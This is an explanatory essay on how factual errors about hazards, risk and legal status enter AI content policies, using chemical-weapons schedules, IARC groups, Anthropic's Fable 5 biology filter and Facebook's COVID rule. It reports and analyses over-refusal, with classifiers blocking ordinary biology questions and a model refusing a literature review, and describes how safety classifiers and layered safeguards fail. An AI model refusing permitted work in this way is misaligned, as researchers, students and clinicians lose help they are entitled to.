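# Errors in hazard classification behind AI content policies

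## Hazard, risk and legal status

AI companies limit what their models may discuss. In fields such as chemistry, medicine and biology, these limits rest partly on factual claims, for example that a substance is poisonous, a microbe causes disease or a law controls a chemical. Some of these claims are wrong. A hazard misclassification is a factual error about whether, or how far, something is dangerous or regulated. It can lead a model to refuse a pharmacist's routine question because someone mistook a harmless compound for a poison, or to answer a question it should refuse because nobody recognised the danger.

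The facts behind AI content policies come mostly from outside the AI industry. Toxicologists, health agencies and treaty bodies have classified dangerous things for decades, each for their own purposes, and their work is an obvious source for anyone writing rules for an AI model. These classifications are easy to misread because the everyday word "dangerous" covers several properties that specialists distinguish.

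A hazard is the capacity of a substance, organism, tool or piece of information to cause harm. Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm in given circumstances, and how severe that harm would be. A bottle of drain cleaner is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on the floor beside a toddler, but the risk is much lower in the cupboard. Something is regulated if it is subject to a named law, treaty or official list. Almost everything sold in shops is subject to some law, so calling a chemical "regulated" conveys very little without saying what it is regulated by. Something is dual-use if it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, as a kitchen knife and much of biology can.

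### Strength of evidence and size of danger

IARC, the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), classifies agents by cancer hazard rather than risk. It defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. Agents include occupations, such as working as a painter, as well as chemicals. The agency's expert groups judge how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer. They name hazards even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be slight but widespread, and because exposure levels in many populations are undocumented.

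The agency's own wording did not reflect this for decades. Its series of evaluations began under a title about "carcinogenic risk", and the phrase "identification of carcinogenic hazards" replaced that wording only in 2019, according to IARC's *Preamble* (2019).

Processed meat is the standard example of confusion between hazard and risk. In 2015 IARC placed it in Group 1, the group for agents that convincing evidence shows to cause cancer in humans, which also includes tobacco smoking and asbestos. *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), a set of questions and answers WHO issued with the decision, explains that the shared group does not make the three equally dangerous. It cites estimates that attribute about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, compared with more than 200,000 to air pollution, 600,000 to alcohol and about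 1 million to tobacco, roughly thirty times the figure for processed meat.

The evidence against red meat was weaker than the evidence against processed meat, so IARC put it one group lower, among agents that probably cause cancer. Yet WHO reported that, if the suspected link is real, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 cancer deaths a year, more than the figure for processed meat. The groups rank the certainty that an agent causes cancer, so the agent in the lower group may still do more harm.

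Percentages can mislead in a similar way. WHO cited an analysis of ten studies which estimated that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. That increase is relative to the existing risk. If 40 people in every 1,000 would otherwise develop the disease (a round number chosen for illustration), an 18% increase brings the total to about 47. Someone drafting content rules could copy "Group 1" or "18%" correctly from a reliable source and still misread it, taking "Group 1" to mean "most dangerous" or "18%" to mean that 18 people in 100 fall ill.

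### What the Chemical Weapons Convention lists and what it bans

A chemical's legal status is separate from its hazard and its risk. Nearly every country has renounced chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. An annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Two ordinary chemicals show why these schedules are not an inventory of dangerous substances, although they look like one.

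Triethanolamine is entry 17 on Schedule 3 in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, and it is also a lawful cosmetic ingredient. The European Commission's list of restricted cosmetic ingredients allows substances of this class at up to 2.5% in leave-on products, and sets conditions on purity and contaminants for both leave-on and rinse-off products. The two lists serve unrelated purposes. Treaty inspectors use the first to keep track of the chemical, and European regulators use the second to protect people who put it on their skin. Triethanolamine's place on the chemical weapons schedules is therefore not evidence that a hand cream containing it is dangerous.

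Chlorine shows the opposite mismatch. It appears on none of the three schedules, as The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological disarmament, points out. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but armed forces have also used it as a weapon. An investigation team of the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard of proof in international fact-finding and falls short of a criminal verdict, but the team drew on 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples.

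The table below sorts four substances by both properties. "Dangerous" here means highly toxic, and "regulated" means named on one of the Convention's schedules.

| | Regulated (on a schedule) | Not on any schedule |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Phosgene | Chlorine |
| **Not very dangerous** | Triethanolamine | Table sugar |

A person who assumes that listed substances are dangerous and unlisted ones are safe will be right about phosgene and sugar but wrong about the other two.

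The Convention's ban covers chlorine weapons even though the schedules do not list chlorine, because the ban does not depend on the schedules. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently through its chemical action on life processes. Every toxic chemical, and every chemical used to produce one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks, for example, to keep chlorine for treating water. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon whether or not a schedule lists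 it.

The legal status of tear gas depends on how it is used, even though the substance is the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals that are not on its schedules and whose irritant effects soon pass. Police may use them domestically, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare.

The schedules identify chemicals for verification through declarations and inspections. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Commercial usefulness helps determine which schedule a chemical belongs to, so the numbers one to three are not a simple scale of toxicity. The criteria for Schedule 1 include having little or no peaceful use. Those for Schedule 2 include not being produced in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes, while a Schedule 3 chemical may be one that industry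 makes in bulk. Schedule 3 therefore includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as well as a cosmetics ingredient.

The OPCW applies the term "dual-use" to chemicals and equipment that have peaceful civilian uses but can also serve as weapons or be used to make them. Chlorine and triethanolamine both qualify, though chlorine is highly toxic and triethanolamine is not. The term indicates that a harmful use exists, but not how likely that use is or how much harm it would cause.

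This matters for AI because a user's purpose is hard to judge from a conversation. A treaty inspector can visit a plant, count drums and compare the quantity with the stated business, but a model has only a few lines of text from a stranger. Lists are attractive because software can check a name against a list but cannot check an intention, so a rule about purposes can easily turn into a rule about names.

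### From a usage policy to a refusal

A model's refusal usually results from a fairly long chain of decisions. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the main techniques for biology, which can also be applied to chemistry. In an invented example, somebody asks a model why their hand cream contains triethanolamine.

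The chain starts with the usage policy, a company's published rules on what its models may be used for. Suppose it forbids help with chemical weapons. That is sensible, but too general to train software on, so staff write more detailed rules on which topics and requests the ban covers. A factual error can first enter here. If the staff believe that the schedules are a list of weapons, their rules may class every question about a scheduled chemical as a weapons question. The ban would then wrongly cover questions about the hand cream, and everyone who applies the rules faithfully would repeat the mistake.

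Developers next collect or generate large numbers of example requests and answers, and a person or another model labels each one "harmful" or "safe". Labelling is the second stage at which errors can enter. Even if the rules are accurate and exempt cosmetics by name, a labeller who doesn't know chemistry may see a long chemical name and mark the question as harmful.

Companies then use the labelled examples for training in two ways, often together. The first is to train a safety classifier, an automated system that screens requests or answers and flags those it classifies as disallowed. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that developers train using explicit rules about permitted and restricted content, and that estimate the probability that a text is harmful. The second is to train the main model itself. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model to imitate examples of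 good behaviour, including some refusals. They may also have people, or an AI system following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and then reward the model for producing the preferred kind.

**The third point of entry is what the model has already learned.** A language model learns from a vast amount of text about chemicals before it is trained on any safety labels, and some of what it learns is false or garbled. No set of rules covers every substance, so under a rule against helping with "highly toxic agents", the model has to determine which agents qualify. The same is true of a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier. The Forum warns that a classifier may misinterpret its rules, and that feedback from AI systems is only as good as their interpretation of the principles. But a model can interpret a rule correctly and still misapply it because it has the toxicology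 wrong.

A request treated as hazardous can end in a refusal, a block or a fallback. In a refusal, the model declines to help. In a block, a separate classifier stops the exchange, regardless of how the model would have answered. In a fallback, the system reroutes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's help page for an older model, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, describes a block after which the user could change models manually. When the filters stopped a message, the user saw an error message and could switch to the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic built those filters to stop extended work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not intend them to stop general scientific discussion, and acknowledged that they sometimes flagged legitimate questions.

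How far an error spreads depends on where it enters. One labeller's mistake affects a few examples, and correct labels on similar ones may outweigh it. A false sentence in the rules can affect every label, and through the labels both the classifier and the main model. Such an error can weaken layered safeguards, which developers rely on heavily. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several imperfect layers whose failures are unrelated, so that one catches what another misses. If two filters independently miss one in ten disallowed requests each, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both learned from a rule that treats unlisted chemicals as harmless, both may miss the same requests about chlorine, and the second filter adds little protection on that subject.

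### False positives and false negatives

In a content filter, a false positive is a permissible request or answer that the system flags or refuses, like the question about hand cream. A false negative is a disallowed request or answer that it lets through. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model or system refuses legitimate requests.

Even a fairly accurate filter can flag far more legitimate requests than disallowed ones, because most people are asking for ordinary reasons. If 100 of a million requests are disallowed, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 95 disallowed requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare offence.

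Most classifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system steps in. Lowering this cut-off catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work, so as long as the classifier stays the same, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Correcting a factual error can avoid this trade-off. Once the rules, labels and model all reflect that triethanolamine is an everyday cosmetics ingredient, the system allows questions about hand cream without helping anyone make a weapon. The correction has to be about as precise as the fact, however. If a developer discovers that the filter overlooks chlorine and responds by flagging every mention of it, the filter will also flag routine questions about swimming pool maintenance.

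## Factual errors, value judgements and deliberate caution

When a filter blocks a question about swimming pools, there are at least four possible causes. Only one is a factual error, such as someone at the company thinking pool chlorine is a weapon.

Staff may block a question because they hold a false belief, for instance that a treaty bans private purchases of chlorine. Or they may have the facts right and still decide that stopping one rare attacker is worth turning away many pool owners, a value judgement that a reasonable person could dispute. They may also know that the question is harmless but deliberately block it and all similar questions because their classifier confuses it with harmful ones. Content that a company judges very likely benign but blocks as a precaution is called a safety margin. Finally, the software may have failed, for instance by not applying an exemption that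 the company had granted.

A pool owner whose question is blocked sees the same message whatever the cause. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would change the decision. If the block rests on a false belief, a toxicologist or a lawyer can end it by supplying the right fact. If the dispute is about how to weigh the possible harms, the toxicologist can do little, because the company already agrees about the chemistry. If the company is being deliberately cautious, a better classifier would allow a narrower safety margin. A technical fault needs an engineer. These causes often overlap. For example, a company may choose a wide margin because it has overestimated a danger.

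### The blocking threshold

Decision theory has a standard rule for choices of this kind. Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to harm. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of answering a request that leads to harm. Blocking does damage only when the request was harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Answering does damage only when harm follows, so its average cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

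p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

and this rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Suppose a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10,000. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others used with the formula below.) The threshold is then 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. If staff believe a request carries a 1-in-1,000 risk, which is about ten times the threshold, the system should block it. If the true risk is one in a million, about a hundredth of the threshold, the system should allow it. In this case a factual error causes the block, and correcting the error removes it.

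Changing the costs can reverse either decision without any change in the facts:

| Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Request with a 1-in-1,000 risk | Request with a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 1% | Answer | Answer |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 0.01% | Block | Answer |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | about 0.00001% | Block | Block |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1% | Answer | Answer |

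The probability p is a matter of fact, though often poorly known, while the weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement. Researchers can estimate how many people an attack would injure, but no experiment can determine how many delayed vaccine projects are as bad as one attack. A company that gives a miss a weight of 10,000,000 will block the one-in-a-million request even though it knows exactly how small the risk is. An expert who objects that the request is almost certainly harmless will be right, but will not give the company any new information.

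A developer can also block a request out of uncertainty, without believing anything false. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a request carries a 1-in-1,000 risk, and a four-in-five chance that the risk is one in a million, the weighted average is about 1 in 5,000. That is above the 0.01% threshold, so the developer should block the request for now. If research then establishes the lower figure, the developer should lift the block, but it would be a little unfair to call the original decision a mistake.

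The value of p depends on the topic, on who is asking, and on uplift, which is the help a model gives a would-be wrongdoer beyond what other sources give. The size of that uplift is a contested empirical question. A more capable model may offer more of it, so a company can, without contradiction, let one model answer a question and block another from answering it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions that Claude Fable 5 passes to a weaker model, because Anthropic, which makes both, considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field.

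A wrongful block does less harm when the user's question goes to a weaker model than when it is refused outright, because the user still gets an answer. This lowers the threshold for blocking, so a company that replaces refusals with fallbacks has a reason to block more requests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a very broad filter on biology. The company had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened the filter because it worried that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the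 task. Anthropic argued that the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" and had expected many false positives. The alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while research on the classifier continued. The decision therefore mostly disadvantaged biologists and largely benefited people in other fields, such as programmers. One can object that this was unfair or unwise, but it is hard to call it a mistake about biology.

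Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers sessions on all subjects and includes interventions over cybersecurity and over attempts to copy the model's abilities. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the overall rate could be this low even if the filter blocked nearly every biologist.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small undated test, gives a rough idea of how often Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless questions. The tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none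 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The tester concluded that the classifier did not seem to separate a mention of biological concepts from research biology. That is plausible, although the higher block rate for school biology than for virology may be due to chance in a small sample. If the two subjects had the same underlying rate, a gap at least as wide would appear about one time in ten. The overall figure of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, and would have been higher with more biology and less philosophy. The test cannot reveal a false belief about giraffes, because Anthropic had already announced that it was blocking almost everything in the field, and a refusal rate does not show the reason for the refusals, whether it comes from a quick test like this one or from a benchmark such as RefusalBench.

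In this test, the blocked questions returned an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model. The tester was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job. In that setting, a wrongful block was more disruptive than a fallback to the weaker model would have been.

### The August revision

In August Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution, the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, and described benign uses in detail. They asked internal and external experts for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

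A safety margin can shrink because a classifier gets better at separating risky questions from safe ones, so we can't conclude that 85% of the old fallbacks were factual errors. Suppose a classifier receives 900 homework questions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, and 100 laboratory questions that each carry a 1-in-100 risk. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat all 1,000 questions as carrying the average risk of about 1 in 1,000. If answering a harmful question is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it should block them all. A better classifier that can separate the groups should answer the 900 and block only the 100, even though nobody's beliefs about homework have changed.

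Anthropic said the revision made the classifier better at discerning subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions, but did not mention any false statements about substances or organisms in the old rules. The experts may have corrected some, but the published result does not show how much of the improvement came from corrected facts, clearer wording or better training examples.

The 85% figure also needs to be read alongside a miss rate, because a higher cut-off would have reduced fallbacks too, but with more misses. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no miss rate. The company also described the 85% inconsistently. In August, it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, described it as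 the fall in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different quantity and covers a narrower range of questions.

People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork gained the most, as did health professionals who wanted help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also said some false positives would inevitably remain, because the classifier would still flag some very low-risk requests inside its safety margin.

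### Complaints from researchers

Users complained about biology blocks before Fable 5 existed. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by the technology site The Register, describes more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about the programming tool Claude Code. Some users said the safeguards had flagged ordinary software development or computational work on the structure of biological molecules. Others said Claude had refused to process prompts in Russian.

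One item on the list looks like a technical fault. Some customers approved for cybersecurity work found that the system did not recognise their exemptions when they connected through the API, the interface that programs use to reach the model. If their account is right, Anthropic had already decided that these customers could ask and the software failed to apply that decision, so nobody needed to reconsider the danger.

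The best-documented biology complaint comes from *Asking open models about molecular biology*, by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick (2026). In September 2026 they asked several models about clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample, usually to find the cause of an infection. Human DNA tends to swamp the microbial DNA, and they wanted a literature review on how a soap-like plant compound is used to remove it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the technique well, graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the best runs of two open-weight models scored 85%.

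Constantinides and Quick joked beside the refusal in their table of results, "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" According to the notice they quote from Opus 5.5, the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable than its predecessors, and these safeguards sometimes flag work close to biology research. That would make the refusal a result of the model's abilities more than of any belief about soap. However, the notice is a standard text and doesn't explain this particular decision. A bad label or a badly drawn rule could have produced the same refusal.

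Constantinides and Quick also called Claude's guardrails erratic. An earlier Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A deliberate trade-off is unlikely to produce that pattern, so an imprecise classifier or a fault is the more likely cause. However, this is the experience of two researchers, who describe their comparison as a single example. People also tend to report the blocks that annoy them and not the questions that went through, so complaints can show that wrongful blocks happen but not how often.

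### The argument for wide margins

The reasoning behind a launch like Fable 5's can be set out in five premises:

1. A biological attack could be catastrophic, so a miss could cost vastly more than a wrongful block.
2. The newest models could give real help to someone planning one.
3. People who want such help exist, and they can pass for ordinary researchers.
4. Classifiers cannot yet separate their requests reliably from legitimate ones.
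5. A wrongful block costs little and will not last long.

If all five are true, a company should block most of the field at first and open it up as its classifiers improve.

Few people dispute the severity of the worst case, but severity alone can justify almost any block. As the potential harm from missing a dangerous request grows, the threshold for blocking approaches zero, and eventually even the giraffe question is blocked. Anthropic called the potential harm from misuse catastrophic but did not quantify it, so outsiders cannot check whether a given margin of caution follows from the company's own values or goes well beyond them.

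Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and significantly help a malicious actor. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, had earlier cited a "combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility" as the reason to prioritize biological risk. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found a clear rise in biological capability across successive generations of models. Some newer models scored below older ones, but only because their developers had added safeguards that made them refuse risky tasks.

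Sceptics can answer that a benchmark tests separate skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, while an attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Anthropic's own results are also somewhat reassuring. The company tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and concluded that it fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. Anthropic still kept the restrictions on research biology. The premise that Fable 5 adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere matters more than the others for the subject of factual error, because it is an empirical claim. If it is false, the margin of caution rests on a mistake, even if it was deliberate and carefully explained.

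Anthropic cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that malicious actors exist. The intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. But states have their own scientists and laboratories, and anyone Claude refuses can try another model. Constantinides and Quick got good answers from open-weight models for as little as four cents each. The availability of other models weakens the case for blocking ordinary questions, which many models can answer. It matters much less for tasks that only the most capable models can do, which is where Anthropic claims uplift.

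The claim that classifiers cannot separate good requests from bad is true of some parts of biology and false of others. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Vaccine makers may also have to grow the microbe they hope to defeat. In such work, a legitimate request and a malicious one may differ only in purpose, which a classifier cannot be retrained to detect. However, Anthropic allowed most school biology about two months after launch, so the difficulty of separating requests could justify that part of the block only for a short time.

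The weakest premise is that wrongful blocks do little harm. This is reasonable enough for a pupil who gets a slightly worse answer about giraffes, but for a drug researcher it conflicts with what Anthropic says about its own models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, helped its protein design experts speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Withholding that kind of help could delay a treatment. In the table above, raising the harm assigned to a wrongful block from 1 to 100 lifts the threshold from about 0.01% to about 1%, and the 1-in-1,000 request goes through. The restriction on professional work was still in place in November 2026, five months after the launch, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directed life scientists who wanted the advanced capabilities to a verification programme.

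Together, the premises make a fairly good case for a broad filter at launch and for continuing to restrict fields such as virology. They make a much weaker case for continuing to filter elementary biology once a classifier can recognise it.

### Verified access for professionals

If purpose distinguishes a vaccine maker from an attacker, a company can try to establish a user's purpose before the conversation starts. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale with earlier classifiers. It exempted some users after manually vetting the legitimacy of their organisations, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

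Anthropic has since built a larger scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Anthropic developed access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, when only a set of US organisations could use the model. By November, life scientists could apply through the programme for advanced capabilities, and Anthropic was offering vetted participants the newer Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

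OpenAI has taken a similar route. In April 2026 it launched models for life sciences research to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). It reserved them for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. OpenAI's *Rosalind* now offers the specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to a wider group of eligible organisations, although OpenAI's *Request access* still describes a limited release. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations a separate tier of access to its general models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

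OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also makes a more ambitious argument for vetting. It argues that the institutions that detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats themselves, and that advanced AI should give these defenders an advantage. If so, wrongly blocking a biodefence laboratory delays its work and may also leave the public less protected against the attacks the filter is meant to prevent.

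Vetting lowers p in the formula. Suppose a certain virology question carries a 1-in-1,000 risk when a stranger asks it, and vetting removes 99% of that risk. The risk falls to 1 in 100,000, which is below the 0.01% threshold, so the system should answer. The virus is as hazardous as before, and the risk is lower only because the group of people who may ask about it has changed.

The benefit therefore reaches only members of the group. Both companies' schemes are built largely around organisations, which is a problem for a student, an independent researcher or a doctor at a small clinic. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Vetting also doesn't prevent all misuse, because an approved employee can abuse an account or lose control of it.

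A verification scheme does not correct factual errors in the rules. If the rules list a harmless compound as a nerve agent, a verified chemist may get an answer while an unverified pharmacist with the same question does not. The scheme could make the error harder to find, because the chemists most likely to notice it would no longer encounter it.

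## Errors in the wording of policies

A written rule can be factually wrong even if everyone applies it perfectly. American supermarkets sell melatonin, a hormone that people take to help them sleep, without a prescription. Suppose a company's rules describe it as a prescription drug. The classifier flags questions about buying it, and internal auditors find nothing wrong because they compare each decision with the rule but don't check whether the rule is true.

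A prohibition such as "Do not help anyone build a weapon" can be unwise, but it can't be true or false because it is an instruction. Factual errors enter through whatever the drafter adds to it, such as a definition, an example or a reason. For example, if the rule goes on to mention "chlorine, which international law bans", it contains a false claim.

### Four forms of error

Drafters sometimes use an official list as a measure of danger. They can make this mistake with the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention or with national drug laws. The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, largely by their potential for abuse and whether they have an accepted medical use. LSD is in Schedule I, the strictest, while fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat severe pain. A company that ranked drugs by schedule would therefore rate LSD as more dangerous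 than fentanyl, even though fentanyl contributes to tens of thousands of American deaths a year and LSD to very few. The Act also excludes alcohol and tobacco from its definition of a controlled substance, although both kill far more people than most of the drugs it covers.

A category can be so broad that it groups very different things together. "Regulated goods" could include heroin, antibiotics, hunting rifles and contact lenses. This does no harm if the category is used only for filing, but it leads to errors when someone makes a claim about the whole group. For example, "regulated goods are dangerous" is true of heroin but not of contact lenses.

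Some statements are true when a drafter writes them but become false later. Canada legalised recreational cannabis on 17 October 2018, so any policy that described it as illegal there became wrong that day. Scientific knowledge tends to change more gradually, and drafters have no official date to remind them to update the rules.

A policy on melatonin can mistakenly treat one country's law as universal. Britain requires a prescription for it, but the United States does not. A British drafter and an American drafter could each check their own country's law, write opposite rules for a worldwide product, and both be wrong about many of its users.

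### Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19

One well-documented factual problem in a content policy was in the rules for what people could post on Facebook and Instagram. Those rules didn't cover what an AI model could discuss, but the drafting problem is the same.

Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a running post by Facebook's vice-president for integrity, records both the company's rule for removing false claims about COVID-19 and the rule's withdrawal. In April 2020 Facebook was removing false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. It left most other false claims up, but added warning labels and reduced their circulation. Early in 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, called the standards for removal "inappropriately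 vague", according to Nieman Lab (2021), a site that covers journalism.

On 8 February 2021 Facebook announced a longer and more explicit list of claims it would remove, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies. The list included the claims that vaccines do not work, that they cause autism, and that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook called all of these debunked. It began enforcing the list immediately and warned that it might remove pages, groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims. Nieman Lab saw the list as an attempt to clarify the standards. In its formal reply to the Board, Facebook (2021) also pointed to the detail and examples it had added.

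The company reversed the rule about the virus's origin on 26 May, after 107 days. Rosen attributed the reversal to "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultation with public health experts. The Associated Press (2021) reported rising pressure worldwide to investigate where the pandemic began, including the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory.

The origin of the virus did not change between February and May, but how confident anyone could claim to be about it did. Facebook treated the question as closed when it called the claim debunked. That was probably too confident from the start, because a team convened by the WHO was still in Wuhan studying the origin when Facebook announced the rule.

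When Facebook dropped the rule, it stopped removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made, but it did not endorse the claim. Calling the claim debunked in February 2021 was a mistake even if the claim turns out to be false. The rule's wording was also narrower than the public argument. A moderator who followed it exactly would not have removed posts saying that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory, because such a virus would not be man-made.

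The list also grouped claims with very different evidence behind them. Large studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, while research into the virus's origin was at an early stage. The claim about the origin also fitted poorly with the company's reason for removing posts. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, from Facebook's parent company, describes a two-part test in which health authorities must conclude that a claim is false and that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. It is much easier to see how a post recommending bleach could injure someone than how a theory about a laboratory could.

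In July 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether its COVID-19 policy was still appropriate, or whether it should label or demote false claims instead of removing them (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). The Board answered in April 2023 with *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. It advised Meta to keep removing misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent and significant physical harm for as long as the WHO's declaration of an international emergency lasted. It also told Meta to start reassessing each of the 80 claims it was then removing, and to involve a wider range of people in doing so.

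Reviewing the claims one at a time makes sense because the evidence for one can change while the evidence for the others stays the same. However, the Board took as given Meta's insistence on a single global approach, so it did not recommend different rules for countries in different circumstances. The WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, and in June Meta promised a "more tailored approach".

### The wording of current usage policies

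AI companies' published rules have produced no equally well-known case. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no plainly false statements about weapons, drugs and other regulated goods, mainly because they make hardly any factual claims about them. Their weaknesses are vagueness, which lets careful readers disagree about what a phrase covers, and breadth, which is sometimes deliberate.

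OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use" and for "illicit activities, goods, or services". OpenAI does not refer to any official list here, so there are no list entries that could become outdated. The wording is vague or very broad in places, but not false. It does not specify whose law determines what is "illicit", and the ban on procurement, taken literally, also covers a farmer who wants help choosing a legal shotgun, since OpenAI explicitly includes conventional weapons.

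Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) prohibited instructions for making or accessing "illegal substances, goods or services". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) changed this to "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services", which is much wider. Strictly speaking, the new wording covers an explanation of how to renew a prescription for antibiotics, which Google presumably did not mean to ban. The phrase is an example under a rule against facilitating violations of law, and Google allows exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, among others. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Someone who copied only the phrase into a labelling guide could easily miss this context.

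Anthropic's *Usage Policy* avoids the problem with the adverb "illegally". It prohibits using the company's products to "illegally produce, acquire, sell, or distribute controlled or regulated substances". The legal test applies to what the person does, so a pharmacist who orders morphine through the proper channels does not break this rule.

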